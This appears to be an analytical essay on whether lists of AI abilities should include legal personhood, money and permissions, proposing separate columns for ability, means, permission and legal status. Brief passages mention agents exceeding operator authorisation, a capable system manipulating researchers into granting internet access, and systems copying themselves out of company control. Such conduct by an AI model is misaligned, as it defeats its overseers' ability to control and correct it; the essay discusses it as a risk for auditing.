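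### The decision argument

Another argument applies even to a list without scores, because it concerns what readers will take the entries to mean:

1. Researchers find out whether a system has a skill by testing it.
2. A system has a legal status only if people with the authority to grant it have done so, and they could have refused.
3. Readers expect a list of AI abilities to report what researchers have found, so they may take a new entry for a technical advance.
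4. If the list includes legal status, they may therefore mistake a political choice for technical progress.
5. A list of abilities should avoid this, so it should leave legal status out.

Refusals to grant AI legal personhood are common. Lisa Siraganian recounts in *Tool or Colleague?* (2026) that the European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. Hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter against the idea, and later European Union proposals left it out. Several US states have ruled out AI personhood in advance.

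Voters and their representatives can decide whether AI systems get legal rights, but their votes can't determine whether a model can prove a theorem. In a June 2026 poll cited by the Future of Life Institute, 77% of registered voters said that AI should always be a tool under human control, and only 11% said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

The reasons for refusing AI systems legal rights or money often have little to do with skill. The institute's article warns that a firm could set up an AI entity, have it take risks the firm itself would avoid, and let it fail when things went wrong. The firm could do this however capable the system was.

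Counting legal rights as abilities could make a change in the law look like an improvement in AI. If Argentina's Congress passes the bill on companies without human employees, for example, the entry for "can run a company" in a yearly list of AI abilities might change from no to yes. Readers could easily conclude that agents had become good enough at business, even though the law would not have improved the agents that lost money in all 15 of Andon Labs' businesses.

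The entry would also exaggerate what the bill does. Each of these companies would need a human administrator to oversee it, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that human shareholders would be optional but that a human would remain responsible for the company's debts. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes the bill, under which the company would use its own assets to pay for harm its AI agents caused.

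Harari has warned that if governments went further and gave AI legal personhood, the result could be "corporations without humans", in a remark quoted by the Future of Life Institute. He thought these might become the most successful corporations in the world, lobbying politicians and suing people with no human behind them. His warning begins "If you allow legal personhood", so he treats the status as something people choose to grant, as the decision argument does. He was not discussing lists of abilities, though, and his warning could also support the other side, since such large effects would be a reason to make a change in legal status easy to see.

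According to a reply to Harari on the website of Argentina's presidency, the Presidencia de la Nación, if companies run by AI are riskier than others, the case for giving them legal personality is stronger, not weaker, because it becomes more important to identify the assets that creditors can claim. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) quotes Federico Sturzenegger, the minister responsible for the bill, as saying there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) lists reservations about the bill concerning responsibility, state control, money laundering and jobs.

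Tests could help with the factual part of this dispute, for instance by measuring how often agents break the law or go bankrupt when running simulated companies. But people who agreed on every test result would still have to decide how much risk to accept and who should bear it.

Siraganian's case against AI personhood supports separating findings about AI systems from decisions about their legal status. She contrasts recent writers with Christopher Stone, who argued in 1972 that trees and rivers should have standing in court. Stone treated legal standing as something people construct for their own purposes, in his case to protect the environment. She thinks recent writers instead start from what AI systems seem to be or do, and conclude that the law must treat them accordingly.

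She doesn't discuss lists of abilities, and her claims go much further than the decision argument requires. She doubts, for example, that language models can be said to learn, or that the robot Ai-Da can be said to draw. If she is right, many entries for skills would also have to be removed from the lists. But one of her examples fits the decision argument well. Ai-Da's website credits the robot with a "new painting style" that came from a new robotic arm and new algorithms. The site presents an equipment upgrade as an artist's development, much as a list might present a new statute as a new ability.

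One could object that deployment and access to tools are choices too. A company decides whether its model may search the web, and even which skills to develop. A model may play chess well partly because somebody decided to train it on chess. So the fact that somebody made a choice can't distinguish legal status from skill.

A decision is enough to give an AI system a legal right, but not to make it good at something. A company can choose to train its model on chess, but the training may not work, and somebody has to play against the model to find out. When a parliament lets AI systems make contracts, they have that power as soon as the law takes effect, provided that the courts apply it. Web access is more like this legal power than like skill at chess, because switching it on takes little more than a decision. This is a reason to leave access to tools off the list of abilities too, as Google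 DeepMind's rule of rating a system's potential already suggests.

Legal status does not always come from a decision about AI. If Shawn Bayern is right that American law already lets a program run a company with no human members, no legislature chose that result. But he reached that conclusion by studying statutes, not programs, and legislatures could still amend those statutes. The argument is weaker for money. An operator can give an agent a budget, but an agent can also steal money, and nobody grants it control of what it steals. The case for leaving money off the list therefore rests mainly on the measurement argument.

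A list that leaves out legal status could also mislead people. If Argentina let AI systems own companies in their own names and the list showed no change that year, regulators who relied on it would miss something important. This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents a list of skills as a full account of AI's place in the world, but it doesn't show that legal status is an ability. An optician's report doesn't mislead anyone by leaving out whether the patient has a driving licence, because people don't expect to find that there.

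Labels would also prevent much of the confusion, since few readers would mistake an entry marked "granted by statute" for a laboratory result. The decision argument is therefore strong against a list that mixes skills and legal status without comment, but much weaker if the list explains where each entry comes from.

### The circularity argument

Lists of abilities may also serve as evidence in debates about what legal status AI systems should have. This leads to a third argument:

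1. Many people argue from an AI system's abilities to the legal status it should have.
2. An argument should not include its conclusion among its premises.
3. If legal status counts as an ability, a statement about a system's abilities may already include its legal status.
4. So a list that people use in such arguments should leave legal status out.

In an early example of arguing from abilities, the law professor Lawrence Solum asked in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) whether an AI could serve as a trustee, someone who holds property and manages it for another person's benefit. He imagined a program that at first helps a human trustee with the paperwork. Later it makes the investment decisions while the human signs the documents, and finally someone sets up a trust with no human trustee.

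Solum thought the law should first ask whether the program was competent to serve as a trustee. It would have to invest sensibly, treat the beneficiaries fairly, decide when to settle a lawsuit and cope with surprises. In one of his examples, a trust tells its trustee to buy Imperial Russian government bonds, and then a revolution makes them worthless. A good trustee would stop buying them, but a bad program might keep buying because the price was low. Researchers could test a current model on all of this with a simulated trust.

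Solum kept legal status out of the evidence. He distinguished legal capacity, whether the law will allow an AI to be a trustee, from practical competence, whether it could do the job if the law allowed it. An AI that was a legal person might own itself, but he refused to assume this because it "begs the question", and supposed instead that a company owned the AI.

A person can have the legal right to do something without having any ability to do it. Solum found that American law lets any person be the trustee of any trust, no matter how complicated the trust or how poor the person's judgement. The legal guide he cites includes even infants, although a court once removed an infant trustee.

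He worried that an AI with no assets could not pay for its mistakes, but suggested that it might buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human trustee could. To take on a trustee's liabilities, an AI would then need a record good enough to satisfy an insurer rather than a fortune of its own, and such a record is evidence of skill.

Money is more prominent in *Artificial Agents*, a later paper by Samir Chopra, a computer scientist, and Laurence White, who worked for a British financial regulator. They expected an agent's practical capacity to perform cognitive tasks to be of primary importance when a legal system decides whether to recognise it as a person. They also listed "the ability to control money", meaning to receive, hold and pay money and to stay solvent.

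Evidence of an agent's abilities can easily end up including its legal status. Staying solvent takes skill, but holding money in an ordinary bank account depends on a bank accepting the agent as a customer. The bank might refuse because the agent is not a legal person. A legislature might then deny the agent personhood because it has never held money, leaving it with neither an account nor personhood. Chopra and White avoid most of this problem by saying that agents would first have to handle money on behalf of other people, which an agent can do without any legal status of its own.

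They also deny that ability determines legal status. A company can do nothing without people to act for it, but it is still a legal person. In contract law, they expect the qualities of the agents to matter less than questions such as how to divide risk efficiently.

Katherine Forrest, a former US federal judge, similarly wrote in the *Yale Law Journal Forum* in 2024 that AI's increasing cognitive abilities would bring the question of its personhood before judges, but she also called legal personhood a flexible and political concept.

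Suppose a government used totals like those in the invented list and granted full legal personhood to any system that scored at least 65. The agent that already has property and contract rights scores 68 and qualifies. An identical agent without those rights scores 48 and the more skilful rival scores 60, so neither qualifies. The first agent would gain further rights because of those it already had, while the others would fail partly because they had none.

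An argument that a system's abilities justify giving it rights is not circular if it names each ability separately. Someone might argue that a system should be allowed to own property because it invests well, keeps accurate accounts and pays its debts, and none of these reasons depends on its legal status. Even an existing right can be part of a sound argument. If a system had been allowed for five years to make contracts worth up to $1,000 and had kept every one, this would be a reason to raise the limit. The evidence would be the system's conduct, and the right would only have given it the chance to produce that evidence.

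Listing legal rights among an AI system's abilities does not always make an argument for granting it rights circular. A lawyer who reads the entries one by one can ignore those that concern legal status. The risk arises when entries are combined into totals, thresholds or summary terms such as "highly capable", which hide which entries a system has satisfied. For example, a law that granted rights to every AGI would be circular if its definition of AGI required a system to have rights already. The circularity argument is therefore a good reason to keep legal status out of definitions and combined scores, but a weak reason to keep it out of an itemised list.

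### Personhood as a standing

Some writers think it is a mistake to base personhood on abilities at all. Emad Mostaque, who founded the AI company Stability AI, calls personhood "a standing, not a score" in *Personhood in the Intelligence Age* (2026). A newborn has done nothing to earn it, and people do not lose it when they fall into a coma. The UN committee on disability rights takes a similar view of legal capacity.

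Mostaque also thinks testing for personhood is dangerous. He argues that when a test relies on a property that comes in degrees, whoever can adjust that property decides who counts as a person. A score that included legal rights would be especially easy to adjust, because a parliament could move a system above or below the threshold of 65 by changing its rights, without changing the system itself or repeating a test.

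In his own view, personhood depends on origin. People are persons because they belong to a human line that a community keeps and protects, while a machine made from owned materials for a chosen purpose is property, however capable it becomes. He adds that a machine that could suffer would be owed kindness and perhaps, in time, freedom, but not membership in the community.

Many people will doubt that origin matters so much. Chopra and White report Solum's answer to the related argument that AI systems must belong to their creators: scientists might one day build a human being from DNA, and few would accept that she was their property. She would be a hard case for a test of origin, because she would be both human and designed by someone.

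Someone can agree that personhood is a standing without agreeing about origin. But Mostaque is writing mainly about moral personhood, which makes it wrong to own somebody. He regards the legal personhood of companies and rivers as a tool, granted and withdrawn for legal purposes. His slogan therefore doesn't show that an AI system's contract rights can't be measured. Someone can have more or fewer legal rights, as English wives did, and anyone could count them.

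If Mostaque is right, nobody should argue from abilities to personhood, so the first premise of the circularity argument does not describe good reasoning. This does not support adding personhood to the list, because it would then be something no system could gain by performing better.

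## Recording abilities, permissions and resources separately

A third position accepts that rights and money matter but gives them their own columns beside the list of abilities. Suppose a bicycle workshop uses an AI agent to buy tyres. The agent's record might read as follows:

- **Narrow ability:** finds the cheapest reliable supplier in 88 of 100 test problems
- **Means:** a company card with a limit of $1,000 a month
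- **Permission:** may buy tyres and inner tubes, and nothing else
- **Legal status:** none, since the workshop owns the money and is the party to every contract

The card would also pay for a guitar, so the agent has the means to do something it has no permission to do. A single entry such as "can spend $1,000" would hide this. Listing both tools and money in the column for means also meets the demand for consistency between them.

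None of the schemes below uses exactly these four columns, but each separates some of them.

### Affordances and three kinds of capability

The most detailed vocabulary comes from Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. They work at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and they wanted to help auditors work out what a system might do to the world. They keep a system's affordances apart from its capabilities, and they distinguish three sets of capabilities:

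- **Absolute capabilities** are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot that sits in storage and isn't running still has the absolute capability to hold a conversation.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. A system without an internet connection has no contextual capability to browse the web, however good it would be at browsing.
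- **Reachable capabilities** are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do after obtaining more affordances from where it is now. A model that cannot add two six-digit numbers may be able to open a calculator on a website, which puts the sum within reach.

Every contextual capability is also reachable, and every reachable capability is also absolute. Extra affordances enlarge the sets of contextual and reachable capabilities but do not change the set of absolute capabilities.

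Absolute capability is close to narrow ability, and contextual capability is close to wide ability. Because of the words "right now", contextual capability is also close to specific ability, which *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) discusses in relation to AI models.

The definition of absolute capability may be too broad. "Any hypothetical set of affordances" could include a hired interpreter, so a model that knows no Japanese but can write an email would have the absolute capability to get a letter translated from Japanese. Most systems that can ask for help would then have most absolute capabilities. The word "suitable" in the definition of narrow ability could cause the same problem. The writer of a record can avoid it by stating the affordances in each entry, as in "adds six-digit numbers without a calculator".

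It is also hard to distinguish affordances from parts of the system. Sharkey and colleagues count a model's standing instructions (its system prompt) as part of the system. They say that putting a manual for hacking software in the prompt may give the system an absolute capability that the model alone lacks. But under their definition, a model that could have read the same manual on a website already had that capability, because the website is an affordance. Money is easier to classify. Even if an operator puts the password to a bank account in the prompt, the money stays at the bank, so it belongs under means.

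This scheme has no separate column for permission. Sharkey and colleagues mention guardrails that make an advanced agent ask a human before it uses financial resources, runs code or starts new copies of itself. If the guardrail blocks payments until someone approves them, it removes an affordance. If the operator has only told the agent not to pay, and the card still works, the agent has the affordance but not the permission. In several incidents that came to light in 2026, AI agents went beyond what their operators had authorised, so they were evidently able to do things they were not permitted to do.

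Security specialists already decide and check permissions separately. The UK government's voluntary *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025) tells developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and to assess the risks of granting them. These permissions are often technical settings, such as access to a customer database. Changing one can alter both what the agent is allowed to do and what it is able to do, so the workshop would need to record it in two columns.

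### The European Union's three lists

The European Union has put a similar separation into official guidance. Companies can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission says the code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Companies that have signed up to the chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report describing such a model's architecture, "capabilities, propensities, and affordances" before they put it on the market. A propensity is a tendency to behave a certain way, such as making things up.

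An appendix gives examples of possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other sources. Several capabilities have a counterpart among the affordances.

| Listed as a capability | Listed with the affordances |
|---|---|
| Using tools | Access to tools, including other AI systems |
| Controlling physical systems | Access to physical systems, including critical infrastructure |
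| Operating autonomously | Level of human oversight |

Neither money nor legal status appears in the three lists. But the lists are only examples, and a payment tool is a tool, so a company could reasonably report its model's access to a funded account. Nothing in the entry for tools would prompt the company to state the balance, although $50 and $5 million present very different risks.

Legal status would be harder to include. The closest entry is a propensity called "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for other people's legally protected interests or for the legal duties a person in a similar position would have. The comparison with a person lets an evaluator judge a model's conduct without deciding whether the model has legal duties itself.

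The chapter tells companies to protect their models against certain outside human hackers, and its glossary lists these hackers' money separately from their skill. They have the skill of about ten experienced professionals, several months to work, up to €1 million to spend and substantial equipment for attacks, but no existing access to the target. A description of an AI agent could use the same headings, so that an evaluator would learn the agent's budget as well as its hacking skill.

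The list of affordances also shows how a column can fill up with items that don't fit elsewhere. Besides access to tools, it includes the number of users, poor security and the balance between attackers and defenders. Some of these describe the world more than the model. Adding ownership and bank balances to the same list might make it hard for readers to find what an agent owns.

If affordances are recorded, a change in them can prompt a new test. Companies that follow the chapter run quick evaluations at "trigger points", which they may define by affordances as well as by time or computing power. Sharkey and colleagues go further and recommend auditing any proposal to expand what is available to a system. If the workshop wanted to raise its agent's limit from $1,000 to $100,000, an auditor could ask how the agent handles larger orders, even though the model would be the same.

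### Autonomy, authority and responsibility

How often an agent must ask a human before acting is partly up to its designers. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that developers can treat autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from an agent's capability and from the environment it works in. They define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

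1. As an **operator**, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. As a **collaborator**, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. As a **consultant**, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an **approver**, the user steps in only when the agent needs consent or gets stuck.
5. As an **observer**, the user can watch the agent and stop it, but does not take part.

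The workshop's owner is an approver if she confirms every payment, and an observer if she lets the agent pay and reads the statement afterwards. She can switch roles in a minute without changing how well the agent chooses tyres. A high level of autonomy also doesn't show that an agent is skilled. Andon Labs' agents, for example, have run businesses that lost money. When the owner has chosen to let the agent pay alone, "controls money without a human's approval" belongs under permission.

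Flemisch, Heesen and other engineers who study automated vehicles distinguish ability, authority, control and responsibility in a 2012 paper on sharing control between humans and machines. For example, a car's software may be able to brake sooner than the driver but have the authority to do so only in an emergency. It may then control the brakes for two seconds, while the driver or the manufacturer remains responsible for the result.

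Flemisch and colleagues regard consistency between the four as an important quality of a well-designed system. This is a good reason to have several columns, which a reader can compare. If the workshop's agent had lost money in every trial but had authority to spend $100,000, the mismatch would be obvious from its record. It would also be obvious if a bookkeeper was responsible for payments that she could not stop.

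A later chapter, *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, also adds autonomy and accountability. But more columns are not always better. For a machine that buys inner tubes, the workshop's owner needs to know who can stop a payment and who must answer for it, but she may not need six separate entries.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) sorts the power of people, states, companies and AI systems into economic, epistemic (knowledge-related), narrative, authoritative and physical kinds. It treats some AI systems as actors in society without claiming that they are persons. Its categories could help a government see where AI has influence, but they serve a different purpose from the workshop's record. An agent might have economic power because it bargains well or because somebody gave it a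 large budget, and the workshop's owner would want to know which.

### Legal status in pieces

The column for legal status needs more than one entry. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers, often to solve a practical problem. Kurki also treats personhood as a bundle, divided into passive and active parts, but Leibo and colleagues put more weight on how freely lawmakers could separate the rights and responsibilities. For example, under what they call "sanctionability without suffrage", a court could penalise an AI system that had no vote.

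They borrow the method from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as irrigation systems. She and Edella Schlager used it to divide property rights into separate components.

Leibo and colleagues are pragmatists, so they ask which description of an AI system is useful rather than which one captures its essence. In their view, no test result could by itself make a system a person, because a community has to recognise it as one. This view fits well with listing legal rights in a separate column, though they don't discuss lists of abilities themselves. Someone who thinks personhood depends on consciousness could use the same column, because a system's current legal rights are a matter of public record either way.

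Leibo and colleagues add a requirement that the other schemes lack, which they call addressability. There must be a stable way to identify and reach an AI system before anybody can hold it to a duty. A company has a registered name and office, but an agent may have many copies, some of which run for only a few minutes. They suggest registration with a trusted authority or a cryptographic identity. The record would need the same identifier, or readers could not tell whose rights and money it listed.

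### One model in four settings

To see what the columns add, suppose the workshop places the same model in four settings with equal computing power. In the first, a sealed test environment called the sandbox, it has no connection to the outside world. In the second, it has the company card. In the third, it has a cryptocurrency wallet holding $1,000, and only it has the key. In the fourth, an imagined country where the law lets AI systems own money, it owns $1,000 in a bank account. In each setting, the model has to find the cheapest reliable supplier of 50 tyres, and the bill comes to $400.

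| Setting | Can it solve the test problem? | Can it pay the supplier? | Can it sue a thief? | Can a court make it pay damages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Yes | No | No | No |
| Capped company card | Yes | Yes, with the workshop's money | No, but the workshop can | No, but the workshop may have to pay |
| Sole control of a wallet | Yes | Yes, if the supplier accepts cryptocurrency | No, but the owner of the coins can | No, but its operator may have to pay |
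| Country that grants it title | Yes | Yes, if it can also operate the account | Only if the law also lets it sue | Only if the law also makes it liable |

The answer about the test problem never changes, because it depends on the model's narrow ability and the workshop has kept the testing conditions equal. The answer about paying depends on means, so it changes as soon as the model gets a card. The last two answers depend on the law. They are the same for the wallet as for the card, even though the agent has far more control over the wallet, where no bank can refuse a payment.

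Mukherjee and Chang (2026) see a paradox in agents that act with considerable independence but have no legal personhood, and say it strains legal doctrines built around human minds and acts. They propose a way to map how people, organisations and AI systems each contributed to an event. Such a map might help a court decide whether the workshop or the model's developer should pay for a harmful order, but it would not make the agent a party to the case.

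Sometimes there may be nobody else to sue. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own server and keeps running for years after its owner's death, then causes harm. They compare it to a ship whose owners are out of reach. Under maritime law, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay a claim, although nobody thinks the ship is conscious. They suggest a court might similarly seize an AI's operating capital or "arrest" its software.

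A cryptocurrency wallet is harder to seize than a ship in harbour, however. If only the agent has the key, a judge can order the agent to pay $700 in damages, but the coins will stay where they are unless the agent obeys or somebody can freeze them or extract the key. Whether damages can be collected from the agent therefore depends on both its legal status, which determines whether it is liable, and its resources, which determine whether it has anything a court can take.

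In the imagined country, the parliament has granted the agent only legal ownership. If a thief empties the account, the police might return the money, but the agent can go to court only if the law gives it standing, either directly or through a representative, as with a child. The parliament could also allow such lawsuits without making the agent liable for damages. The agent could then sue the supplier without the supplier being able to sue it, and the supplier would want to know that before extending credit.

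### When one column affects another

A system's skills can change its means and permissions, even though the three have separate columns. An agent that bargains well may earn money, and one that writes persuasively may talk its operator into raising its spending limit. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a dangerous system whose only connection to the world is a terminal through which it talks to researchers. If it is capable enough, it may manipulate them into giving it internet access, so its reachable capabilities could be large even though its contextual capabilities are small.

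They describe capabilities and affordances as "orthogonal", but also expect the two to rise together in highly capable systems. These claims are compatible. Either can change while the other stays fixed; for example, the workshop can cancel the card without making the agent less skilled. But valuable systems attract thieves, and very capable ones might copy themselves out of a company's control, so highly skilled systems may tend to get more access than anyone intended.

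A change in ability can also change authority by ordinary means. Flemisch and colleagues identify such changes in authority and control as a key challenge. A car might take over when its driver falls asleep. A workshop might stop checking its agent's orders after a year without mistakes, and the agent would then have gained permission through reliability rather than persuasion.

Reachable capability is meant to cover such cases, but the definition has no time limit. Suppose an agent starts with $100, wants a $1,000 computer, and reinvests a steady profit of 10% a week. After *n* weeks it has 100 × 1.1ⁿ dollars, which is about $985 after 24 weeks and $1,083 after 25, when it can buy the computer. Using the computer is not among the agent's contextual capabilities on the first day. An auditor who looks six months ahead would count it as a reachable capability, but one who looks one month ahead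 would not.

Without a time limit, an agent that made any steady profit could eventually afford almost anything, and a list of its reachable capabilities would be little help in judging the risks of the coming year. An entry should therefore give a starting point and a period, such as "could obtain a $1,000 computer within six months, starting from $100". Such an entry would still be a forecast. Testers can measure how much an agent earns in a simulated shop, but they cannot easily find out whether a particular employee would give in to it.

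Failing a test is also weak evidence that a system lacks an ability. Sharkey and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can prove that a system has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one, since a different prompt or tool might have brought it out. This affects the abilities column as much as any forecast. Gaps in the columns for resources and permissions are easier to fill, because a bank can state a balance and an operator can state her rules.

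### The lack of a headline answer

A government minister who asks which of two AI systems is more advanced may not want four columns in reply, and a newspaper won't print them. This is a real drawback, because simple scores get attention and a record can't protect anyone if nobody reads it.

People can still combine separate columns into a summary for a particular purpose. Sharkey and colleagues combine absolute capabilities and affordances to decide how much auditing a system needs, and the level rises with either one. Under the EU's Code, written by Samwald and colleagues, companies estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, and may express the result as a single word such as "moderate" or "critical". They must also set risk tiers for the main dangers, defined by capabilities, and may add propensities and other suitable measures to the definitions.

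A single score for every purpose is harder to justify. Suppose one agent solves 90 of 100 purchasing problems and has no money, while another solves 60 and controls $1 million. A developer deciding which model to improve would rank the first higher, but a fraud investigator with time to examine only one might start with the second. A combined score would need an exchange rate between purchasing problems and dollars, and it is hard to see what rate would suit both the developer and the investigator.

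Keeping the record up to date may be the more serious difficulty. Thousands of businesses may use the same model, each with its own budgets and rules. The developer can test the model's abilities once for all of them but may not know how much money each copy controls. The safety chapter of the EU's Code partly reflects this limit on what developers know. It applies to models, not to the larger systems that other companies build with them, although its recitals say assessments should consider the software and computing power around a model as far as its developer can reasonably foresee them.

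A workable record would therefore need entries from both the developer and the workshop. The developer would fill in the abilities column and revise it when the model changed. The workshop would fill in the other columns and have to update them whenever it raised the card's limit, changed its rules or moved the agent to a country with different laws.
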